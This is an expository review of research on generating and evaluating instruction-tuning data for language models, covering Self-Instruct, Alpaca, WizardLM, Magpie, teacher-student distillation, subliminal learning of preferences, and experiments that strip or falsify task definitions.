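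In some of the failures, the model seems to fall back on familiar patterns. Given the sentence "David wears a hat everyday" and an instruction to create alliterations using synonyms, it returned the sentence almost unchanged. Asked to write a Jira ticket (an entry in a system for tracking work) about a new employee's first days, it wrote an email that began "Hi [Manager]" and asked how the process worked. The training data contain a generated email that begins "Hi [Friend]" and also mentions the past few months at work. Wang and colleagues expected most of the gains to be on tasks common in pretraining data, and warned that the method might be brittle with uncommon and creative instructions.

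### Why faulty examples helped

Most of the wrong outputs were still in the right format or partly correct. Even a pair with a false answer can teach the model to respond to a question with an answer of moderate length on the same subject and then stop, which is the behavior GPT-3 lacked. The errors also tend to differ from pair to pair, so the model has no consistent pattern to learn from them. Recurring errors, such as overuse of one label, are more dangerous, and the researchers had trouble getting balanced labels even with the output-first method.

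The way performance grew with more data fits this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after some hundreds of generated instructions, which seems too few to teach many new tasks. On the practical instructions, they continued until about 16,000. The errors still hurt performance, though. When the researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had the much stronger InstructGPT-003 rewrite every output, the resulting model did 10% better in the human evaluation.

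*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that helps to explain how GPT-3 could learn to stop from text it had generated itself. The researchers generated sets of 2,000 examples with different models and trained a T5 on each set. With inputs and outputs from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, the T5 scored 48.7 on a validation set. When plain GPT-3 wrote the instructions and inputs, the score was 44.2, but when it also wrote the outputs, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3's outputs often started with the correct answer and then degenerated into repetition or tangents.

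Self-Instruct avoided this with its prompts. Each prompt for an output gave GPT-3 several complete examples, each followed by the heading "Task:" and the next task. GPT-3 only had to continue the pattern, and the program cut the text off at the next "Task:". Honovich and colleagues, by contrast, gave GPT-3 just the new task and the word "Output:". The tuned Self-Instruct model's ability to stop therefore probably comes largely from a marker that the researchers chose.

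### Data from stronger models

Honovich and colleagues wanted to reduce the human work further, to about an hour. They took 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, showed text-davinci-002 three at a time and had it write a fourth. The model sampled the instructions and inputs at random to get variety, then wrote the outputs by always choosing the most probable token, to improve accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples. Of the 200 that were checked, 56.5% were correct.

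These examples all had the formal layout of the seeds. To vary it, the researchers had the model rephrase each instruction, often more briefly and casually, which increased the dataset to 240,670 examples. Adding the rephrased instructions raised a T5 model's score from 16.0 to 28.1 on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks in their original wording. It lowered the score from 51.9 to 49.3 on Super-NaturalInstructions, whose format the original examples shared. The T5 trained only on the original examples apparently relied on their format, much as models trained on a single human-written style do.

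These data are distilled, meaning that one model wrote them and another learned from them, although people often group them with Self-Instruct's. The data for *Alpaca* (2023), the most famous application of Self-Instruct, are also distilled. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues wanted a capable model that a university could afford to build and study. They used Self-Instruct's 175 seeds and a simplified version of its pipeline, but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 pairs, for under $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on those pairs for three hours.

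Five of the researchers compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on Self-Instruct's practical instructions without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, but this does not make the models equally capable. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made up facts more often; for example, it wrongly gave Tanzania's capital as Dar es Salaam. Its answers were also short, like those of text-davinci-003, so it had evidently picked up that model's style more completely than its reliability.

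### Harder instructions

Self-Instruct gives no control over difficulty, and most of the resulting instructions are easy. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, which has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder. Five kinds of prompt ask the model to add a constraint, deepen the question, make it more concrete, require more steps of reasoning or complicate the input. A sixth asks for a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. In an invented example, "Suggest a name for a bakery" might become "Suggest a two-word name for a bakery that sells only rye bread". Most of the prompts limit each rewrite to 10 to 20 extra words, because a jump to extremely complex instructions would harm generalization.

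The researchers started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds, choosing one of the six prompts at random each time. ChatGPT also wrote the responses, so this is again distillation. They removed a rewrite if ChatGPT judged that it added nothing, if it contained words copied from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt", or if the response was under 80 words and contained "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT could not do the task. About 250,000 instructions remained.

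Human judges compared LLaMA 7B, trained on 70,000 of these, with ChatGPT on 218 test instructions. They preferred ChatGPT overall, 40.8% to 28.0%, but preferred the smaller model on the hardest instructions, 42.9% to 35.0%. The second result comes from only part of a small test that the researchers built themselves. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) later replaced the human-written rewriting rules with rules that a model designs and improves, and reported better results than with the original rules.

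### Responses from web pages and written principles

Another way to deal with bad responses is to start from text that people wrote and generate the instructions. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, to predict the instruction from the response. They then used it to generate an instruction that each of 502,000 passages from web pages might answer. A second copy of LLaMA, trained on the same human-written pairs in the normal direction, rated each new pair on a five-point scale. They trained on the best pairs, used the improved model to rate all the candidates again, and trained once more. In the end they kept about 42,000 pairs.

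Their model with 65 billion parameters beat text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as judge. Without the ratings, adding more pairs did not improve instruction following. Self-Instruct succeeded with faulty data, but its faults were different. A wrong answer from GPT-3 usually still had the form of an answer, whereas a passage from a web page may not answer anything. The tests also differ, since a model cannot beat text-davinci-003 just by ending its answer at the right point.

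In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) wanted to get good responses without using a stronger model. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, generates instructions as Self-Instruct does, with 20 additional prompts for questions that a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events. A base model, LLaMA-65B, then answers each instruction x with a prompt c that contains 16 written principles and five worked examples. In the examples, the assistant first notes which principles apply. The model draws its response y from p(y | c, x). The researchers then remove c and the notes, and train the model to raise p(y | x), so that it gives such answers without the long prompt.

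The trained model did better than the base model with the full prompt. On a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 77% for plain LLaMA to 85%, with most of the gain on harmlessness. But the trained model often answered too briefly or recited Wikipedia without addressing the question. To fix this, Sun and colleagues prompted it to be more thorough and trained the base model on the longer responses. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model, but accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell to 83%. The model still invented information, in violation of its principles.

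In *SELF*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had a model criticise and revise its own responses, then trained it on the revised versions. The model first had to learn to do this from an annotator's criticisms and revisions, and the instructions came from an existing collection.

### Magpie

New instructions tend to resemble the seeds that prompted them. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids seeds by using the chat template. The researchers gave Llama-3-Instruct only the markers that come before a user's message. Since the model continues text, it wrote a plausible user message. They then added the markers that open the assistant's turn, and the model answered it. Repeating this with random sampling produced 4 million instruction-response pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a thousand pairs cost about 12 cents.

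This works even on models whose developers masked the instructions during fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues suspect that these models still retain an implicit memory of the instructions, but leave the question open.

Magpie fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B on 300,000 filtered pairs from the 70-billion-parameter model. On a later version of AlpacaEval, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 25.1%, compared with 22.9% for Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A model trained on 100,000 Self-Instruct pairs generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 7.2%, although the smaller dataset and weaker generator make this comparison somewhat unfair. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Magpie model got 48% right and Meta's got 72%. More than half of the instructions generated by the 70-billion-parameter model were requests for information,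 and few asked for reasoning. Adding 150,000 pairs on mathematics, code and reasoning raised the Magpie model's GSM8K score to 63%.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods often use self-generated instructions for reinforcement learning or preference training instead of supervised fine-tuning. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) does this and also has the model reason before it writes an instruction. The model analyses two seed instructions, plans a new one of similar difficulty and, for mathematics and science, works out the answer. The model then solves the new problem several times, and a filter discards the problem if the most common answer differs from the one worked out at the start.

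In their main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote 5,000 problems, which the researchers used to train its base model with RLVR. The base model averaged 36.1% on four tests of mathematics and science. Training on plain Self-Instruct problems raised the average to 42.7%. Reasoning about only the answers raised it to 49.5%, and reasoning about the problems as well raised it to 53.0%. Most of this 10.3-point gain over plain Self-Instruct came from better answers, which were the weakest part of the original data. The filter removed about two-fifths of the problems and raised the average to 57.2%. For everyday requests, the researchers used DPO and a separate reward model. Instructions written after planning also did better than plain Self-Instruct there, with an average win rate of 53.9% against 47.4%.

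In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) use one model to generate all the training data. The model takes on a persona, such as a member of some profession, and writes a question that this person might ask. Each persona gets only one question, to keep the questions varied. The model then writes two answers and judges which is better, and these judgments are used for preference training. Training on 60,000 such examples raised Gemma-2-9B-it's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 69.2%. Its average on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed, from 74.28 to 74.41. This is what one would expect if the training mainly improved how the model presents its answers.

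In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) take the idea behind backtranslation much further. They turned real users' queries into about 18 million instruction templates and matched these with documents from pretraining collections. This produced billions of instruction-answer pairs, enough to pretrain a model from scratch on them alone.

Distillation also remains common. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene dataset in which Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each wrote about half of the instructions. The developers replaced Self-Instruct's seeds with lists of topics and source documents but kept its ROUGE-L filter.

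### The human part

Wang and colleagues call Self-Instruct "semi-automated", which is accurate because people wrote the seeds and the prompts for every step, chose the overlap limit and the forbidden words, and decided which of the example instructions counted as classification. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies the method as "seed expansion" and distinguishes it from prompting a model with only a topic and a format.

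The choice of seeds and the text around them affect the result. Honovich and colleagues compared their five sets of three seeds by training a T5 on 2,000 examples generated from each. Four sets led to scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth to 41.9. Only one of the three seeds in the fifth set stated a constraint on the output, such as a list of permitted answers, and most of the instructions generated from that set had no constraints. Numbering the seeds as examples led to a higher score (48.7) than adding an explicit request for more tasks (46.9).

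Methods without seeds still depend on people's earlier work. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, an already tuned model produced the personas and judgments, and Magpie can leave the user's turn blank only because Meta had trained Llama-3-Instruct on more than 10 million examples.

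## Comparisons of human-written and generated training data

"Human-written" can describe the instruction, the response or both. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) classifies the best-known datasets by who wrote the instructions and who wrote the responses, and includes three of the four possible combinations. It lists no dataset that pairs generated instructions with human-written responses. That combination is rare, but the instruction backtranslation described earlier is an example.

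| | A person wrote the response | A model wrote the response |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the instruction | Dolly (Databricks employees) | WildChat (users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) |
| A model wrote the instruction | Instruction backtranslation (passages from web pages) | Alpaca (text-davinci-003) |

Many comparisons of human-written and synthetic data change both the instructions and the responses, and usually the subject matter too, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the difference in results.

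### GPT-3 trained on three datasets

Wang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in the Self-Instruct paper. They trained copies of GPT-3 on data the model had generated and on two human-written collections, the T0 data and Super-NaturalInstructions. They took about 50,000 examples from each human-written collection to keep the sizes comparable. They then tested every copy on the 119 held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions.

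| Training data | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 |
| T0 | 37.9 |
| Self-generated | 39.9 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| Self-generated and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The third dataset had a large advantage because it came from the same project as the test tasks. Its tasks were different, but they had the same layout and the same kind of task definition. A model trained on it had seen how such definitions specify an answer and how long the answers tend to be, which affects ROUGE-L scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to this similarity in style and format. Adding the self-generated data still raised the score by two points, though the combined set was also larger.

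The ranking reversed on their 252 practical instructions, where human raters preferred the copy trained on self-generated data to the other two by a wide margin. This test may instead favor the self-generated data, since the researchers who wrote it had also helped write the seed tasks. Each collection therefore won on the test that most resembled it, so these results are weak evidence about whether people or models write better training data.

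### Human instructions with generated responses

Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, in which mainly the instructions differ. They started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. They dropped conversations flagged as toxic, kept only the first user message from each of the others, and removed duplicates, which left 453,889 instructions. They then replaced the original responses with new ones written by two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-IT.

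Some versions of Magpie contain responses from the same two models, but the models also generated the instructions. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each version and on an equal number of their own pairs. They scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Response writer | Pairs | Magpie's instructions | Human instructions |
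|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B-IT | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

In a third comparison, with 300,000 pairs in each set, the model trained on human instructions scored only slightly higher than the one trained on Magpie, 6.54 to 6.40. The two sets also differed in who wrote the responses, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama had written Magpie's responses.

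How the pairs were selected slightly complicates the result. To match Magpie's sizes, Ma and colleagues had a model rate their responses and kept the top-rated pairs, so the 49,052 pairs in the first row are roughly the top ninth of a much larger set. They say they followed Magpie's filtering strategy, but the two datasets may not have been filtered equally strictly. Selection can affect scores, as the best 200,000 pairs with Gemma's responses scored slightly higher than all 453,671 of them (6.50 against 6.40).

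The source of the responses had a much bigger effect in the same experiments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.10 when Ma and colleagues trained it on the human instructions with their original responses, which came mostly from models of mid-2023. Choosing the best response wherever an instruction had several raised the score only to 4.15. Using new responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct raised it to 6.82. This gain of 2.7 points is about four times the effect of changing who wrote the instructions.

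Ma and colleagues also trained three other base models on their full datasets and on the strongest version of Magpie. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B did better with human instructions, but OLMo-2-13B did not. It scored 6.85 with Magpie, 6.49 with human instructions and Llama's responses, and 5.44 with human instructions and Gemma's responses. Ma and colleagues point out that this version of Magpie has conversations of several turns, while their datasets have single turns, and that OLMo-2 scored higher with Llama's responses than with Magpie on the first turn of each question (7.50 to 7.16). This cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three base models also trained on single turns, and with Llama's responses they beat their Magpie counterparts on the second turn too.

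MT-Bench provides only weak support for a general claim. Ma and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and report how much the average varied between samples (about 0.1), but this does not measure how much the average depends on which 80 questions are on the test. GPT-4 may also give higher grades for presentation. The group that built MT-Bench also ran Chatbot Arena, the source of the human instructions, so the test may share their style, much as Super-NaturalInstructions shared its style with one of GPT-3's training sets. The result is decent evidence that real users ask for things that a model leaves out when it generates its own instructions, but weaker evidence about tasks unlike a chat.

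### Imitating a stronger model

In early 2023 several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses and reported that these models had nearly caught up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT with about 37,000 other ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and chat servers.

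About 70 crowdworkers compared the answers blind on 255 prompts and rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, imitation training brought no improvement over the base model and some declines.

Gudibande and colleagues then measured how closely the imitation model matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, sampled a second time, 83%. The lengths of untuned LLaMA's answers were uncorrelated with ChatGPT's, but the imitation model's correlated with them almost as well as those of a second ChatGPT sample did. Asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another, the imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT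 had, but everything in its answer was wrong, which crowdworkers without the relevant expertise could easily miss.

A narrower dataset worked better. Starting from ten examples, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
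| Questions in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that imitating one specific behaviour is feasible, but imitating everything would require an enormous dataset. Answer format probably explains some of the pattern. Natural Questions uses exact-match scoring, which penalises chatty answers, and the narrow dataset called for answers of just a few words. The table therefore understates the broadly trained models' knowledge, and the gain in the last row may not reflect new knowledge.

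Later results have not borne out their pessimism about distillation, at least for reasoning. Small models now learn from long worked solutions written by larger ones, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores for several such models with 7 billion parameters, the size of the smaller LLaMA. The table gives results on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for school students; IFEval, which tests whether responses meet verifiable constraints; and the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval.

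| Model | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.2 | 59.6 | 7.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 57.2 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 73.1 | 42.5 | 8.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, after supervised fine-tuning only | 57.6 | 77.9 | 43.9 |

The first three models can solve competition problems but are poor at keeping to a word limit or giving an answer that a judge likes, which is almost the opposite of Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models. Olmo 3, whose supervised data also covered instruction following and conversation, does far better on both. This fits the older finding that imitation improves a model at what its training data covers.

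The fine-tuning did not necessarily supply the mathematical ability. Base models have improved greatly since LLaMA, partly because developers now include much more mathematics in pretraining. The Olmo 3 base model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 in a late stage of pretraining, before supervised fine-tuning began. But the data for that stage included instructions and reasoning written by larger models, so distillation may have contributed to that gain too.

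### Choosing the teacher

When one model learns from another's responses, the learner is called the student and the other model the teacher. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on Magpie, tested whether better models make better teachers in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. They had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on the answers. Within a family, the larger model was often the worse teacher. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was an exception, as one of the two best teachers overall.

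In a separate comparison of teacher models for one 4-billion-parameter student, GPT-4 did worst. Averaged over two tests that use GPT models as judges, the student won 5.7% of comparisons when trained on GPT-4's answers, 14.9% when trained on Gemma-2-9b-it's and 16.2% when trained on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers led to lower scores because they were shorter. Length is unlikely to be the only reason, because GPT-4's student also came last on the measure that corrects for length. Choosing among one teacher's answers mattered less than choosing the teacher. Training on the best of five answers from Gemma-2-9b-it instead of the worst raised the same student's average by only two points.

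Their main explanation is that a small student model may learn little from answers very different from what it would write. They measure this compatibility by the base student model's average loss on a teacher's responses before fine-tuning, and combine it with a reward model's score for response quality. The combined measure predicted which teachers would work well more accurately than almost all the alternatives they tried. One of the students, Gemma-2-2B, learned most from its own instruction-tuned version.

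Ma and colleagues' results only partly fit this. With English instructions, all four of their students did better with responses from the 405-billion-parameter Llama than with those from Gemma-2-27B-IT, even the student that was itself a Gemma model. Those students were larger, at 7 to 13 billion parameters, so they may have learned better from a strong teacher. With Japanese instructions, the order reversed. Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.64 with Gemma's responses and 5.05 with the larger Llama's, although the two teachers' own scores on the same test differed by only 0.3 points.

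More recent work has developed the idea of matching responses to the student. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) again finds that more accurate teachers do not consistently produce more accurate students, and proposes choosing, for each question, the answer that suits the current student. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version. Several teachers answer instruction x, and the developer keeps the response

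$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \log p_0(y \mid x)$$

where p₀ is the student's probability before fine-tuning. This is the response with the lowest total loss, i.e. the least surprising one. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) reports that the loss on the first few tokens is enough to pick the best teacher, which saves having every candidate write out complete solutions.

*Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from Mistral, suggests that the teacher's training matters as well as its size. In pretraining, the developers got better results by distilling from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. For supervised fine-tuning, they compared two versions of Mistral Medium 3 as teachers, one with preference training and one without. The version with preference training always produced substantially better students, and the advantage remained after the students' own preference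 training.

### Repairing low-scoring pairs

Another way to get better responses is to rework existing data. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, pooled about 300,000 pairs from Alpaca, FLAN, OpenAssistant, WizardLM and Dolly. GPT-4o-mini rated each pair from 0 to 5, and a statistical procedure corrected inconsistent ratings. GPT-4o-mini then combined pairs from the 123,786 that scored 0 to 2 into new ones, checked each new pair for missing context or an answer that missed the question, and revised it according to fixed rules, with at most three attempts at each stage. This produced 54,888 new pairs.

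The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering.

| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring pairs | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| All pairs | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| Low-scoring pairs, each rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| Low-scoring pairs, combined and repaired | 52.2 | 57.4 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the new pairs, but having the same model rewrite the pairs one by one barely helped (third row), which is evidence against ordinary distillation as the explanation. For Llama, though, the lead over the full dataset is within the variation between runs, and simply selecting low-scoring pairs by response length gave 57.0.

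The repaired data also contained many errors. When the researchers checked 30 of the new pairs by hand, only 14 passed all five criteria, and 12 had answers that were unfaithful to their sources or inconsistent. That is no better than the original Self-Instruct data, about half of which was valid. Yang and colleagues add that the process changes the mix of tasks as well as their quality, so the improvement may not come from quality alone.

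### Traits passed on through unrelated data

All these comparisons assume that what a model learns from generated data depends on the data's content. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model in its system prompt that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest, without the prompt about cats. The student became more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

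Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, looked for the conditions under which this happens. LoRA is a cheap way to fine-tune that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

B and A are two thin matrices, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r limits how complex the correction can be. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks and faded at high ranks. A love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of only the low-rank correction. They found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

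The student also had to see a similar prompt in training and in the test. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. It was then trained at LoRA rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with Qwen's default system prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."). Afterward, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same prompt and 12.9% when the test used none. The preference mostly vanished when the researchers switched off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen". With an empty system prompt, the preference depended on the chat template's markers instead, and training without a template removed the effect. This is an unusually clear case of fine-tuning that ties a habit to the text around an instruction, regardless of what the instruction asks.

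The paper's title is somewhat stronger than the experiments can support. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders cannot check whether those results also depend on LoRA. Nief and colleagues focused on favourite animals and counted answers by matching strings, so "wolverine" counts as a wolf. The teacher in these experiments was essentially the student's own starting model with an extra prompt, so the results are most relevant to self-generated data and less relevant to data from an unrelated model.

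### What open recipes use

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their fine-tuning data in full. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. About 285,000 (30%) are generated prompts for mathematics, code and precise instruction following, which the developers kept varied by using some 250,000 personas. Another 100,000 came from WildChat, in which real users wrote the requests and GPT-4 answered them. About 90,000 came from the FLAN collection of labelled datasets. Fewer than 17,000 came from OpenAssistant and No Robots, in which people wrote both the prompts and the responses. *Tulu 3* reports that targeted prompts improved specific skills and that real users' requests were important for general chat.

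They left out ShareGPT, the main source for Gudibande and colleagues' imitation data, because its users had not agreed to have their conversations released or used for training. Ma and colleagues chose teacher models with downloadable weights partly because the terms of proprietary models restrict how others may use their outputs.

Olmo 3, from late 2025, has separate datasets for the version that reasons at length and the version that answers directly. For the reasoning version, the developers gathered prompts from other open collections, filtered them heavily and had models generate the reasoning and the answers. For the direct version, they replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with new ones from GPT-4.1, much as Ma and colleagues had done with the responses in their chat logs.

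The 2.1 million supervised examples in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), whose experiments reuse the direct version's recipe, include 302,406 from WildChat, 227,579 on tool use, 186,345 on Python programming and 136,833 on precise instruction following. Another 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, the same number as in Tülu 3, whose mixture is less than half the size.

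## Experiments that remove or falsify the instruction during training

Researchers test whether a tuned model uses its instructions, or has only picked up the usual length and format of an answer, by training one copy of a base model on real instruction-answer pairs and another on the same pairs with the instructions cut down, scrambled or deleted. If the second copy scores as well as the first, the first may still have learned to use instructions, but its score is no evidence that it did. If the second copy scores worse, something in the instructions helped, though possibly only a small part, such as the list of permitted answers.

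### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

Kung and Peng made this comparison in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, using a small model, T5-Large, and the English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. Each prompt normally held the task's definition, two worked examples and the new input. They simplified the prompts by cutting the definition of a classification task down to its labels and removing the definition from tasks without a fixed set of labels. For instance, one definition explains that the reader will see a short story with two possible middles and must choose the one that makes the story incoherent, answering 1 or 2. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2."

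Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of definition, with 10 to 800 training instances per task. Models given simplified definitions did almost as well as those given the originals, as measured by exact match on classification tasks and ROUGE-L on free-text tasks. A 3-billion-parameter version of T0 gave a similar result on its own data, scoring 61.9 with the original prompts and 60.7 with simplified ones.

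The original definitions did have a small lead when Kung and Peng scored classification with ROUGE-L, which gives partial credit. They examined one task that contributed to this lead, in which the model must say what a number in a text refers to. For 94% of the test items, the answer is the word "REFERENCE" followed by a phrase from the text. Neither model got any of these answers completely right, but the one with the original definition wrote "REFERENCE" 55% of the time, while the other wrote it 4% of the time. The original definition uses that word eight times and no other label more than once, so they suspect that the model picked the most frequent label.

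In a second experiment, the definitions stayed intact, but each training prompt included one worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. The test prompts had correct examples. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on wrong examples did almost as well as those trained on correct ones. With 200 or more, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Wrong examples at test time, however, lowered every model's score, mostly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?". This was true even of the model trained on wrong examples. Its fine-tuning data gave it no reason to copy the relation between an example's input and output, so it had presumably learned to do so in pretraining.

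The first experiment only partly answers the question in the paper's title, because every prompt still contained two correct examples, from which a model can often work out the task. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* that correct examples can also largely make up for a wrong definition at test time. The near-tie therefore shows that a small model gains little from a definition once it has two examples and the labels, but not what the model would do with a definition alone.

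### Guessing among the permitted labels

If the definitions contributed so little, something else must explain the large gain over the untuned T5. Kung and Peng compared the tuned models with a program that picks one of the task's labels at random.

| System | Answers that are permitted labels | Exact match on classification |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5-Large, one training instance per task | 97% | 43% |
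| Random guessing | 100% | 42.6% |
| T5-Large, 200 training instances per task | not given | 52% |

One instance per task is far too little to teach the tasks, and the model was tested on different tasks. But it was enough to teach the model to answer with a label, and that alone raises the score by about 30 points, because many of the tasks have only two or three labels. With 200 instances per task, the model beat random guessing by about nine points, so it had learned something more, but much less than the rise from 12.8% to 52% suggests.

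The same problem can hide a model's ability. T0 scored 34.0% on these tasks, worse than guessing, but only 65% of its answers were permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, its score rose to 51.3%. The same restriction raised the score of T5-Large, trained on ten instances per task, only from 44.3% to 47.1%. T0 was the better classifier, and its exact-match score was poor because it often answered in the wrong format. On tasks that call for free text, T0 scored far lower than T5-Large, with a ROUGE-L of 27.4 against 42.2.

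### Which parts of a definition help

A concurrent study took the definitions apart more finely. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, marked what each sentence of every English definition in Super-NaturalInstructions describes, such as the input, the action or the labels. They then retrained T5 models with one kind of content missing and tested them on 76 held-out tasks with the same content missing. The prompts again included two worked examples. These are some of the ROUGE-L scores:

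| Definition | T5-Large (0.8 billion) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| None | 43.6 | 44.3 |
| Complete, with the words shuffled | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| Without descriptions of the input | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Without the labels and their explanations | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| A form listing category, domain, type of reasoning and labels | 46.8 | 53.2 |

The smaller model lost four points without a definition, and the larger one lost more than nine. Kung and Peng's main results come from the smaller model, so they probably understate how much a definition can help. Nearly all of the benefit came from the labels and their explanations, and a short form with the labels worked about as well as full prose.

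Yin and colleagues also removed the list of labels and the explanations of the labels separately, and found that the models need to know more than which words to output. On classification tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing the list made no difference, but removing the explanations lowered performance by 13 points. "Yes" can mean that a sentence is sarcastic in one task and that a question is answerable in another, and the models evidently used the definition to find out which meaning applied. With new labels, removing the list lowered performance by 16 points, and removing the explanations lowered it by 6.

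Model size does not fully explain how much simplifying the definitions hurts performance. When Kung and Peng trained LLaMA 7B on Super-NaturalInstructions, simplifying the definitions lowered its scores by only about three points on both classification and free-text tasks, although it is more than twice the size of T5-XL. They also tested Alpaca, the same LLaMA model tuned on more varied instructions, without training it on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they replaced the original definitions with simplified ones, its exact match on classification fell from 45.1 to 41.7, and its ROUGE-L score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8.

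A model trained without definitions can learn to rely on the worked example instead, so it doesn't need the definition. Alpaca wasn't trained this way, and its 9.6-point loss shows that it was using the definitions. The loss doesn't show that tuning taught Alpaca to use them, since LLaMA may already have had that ability.

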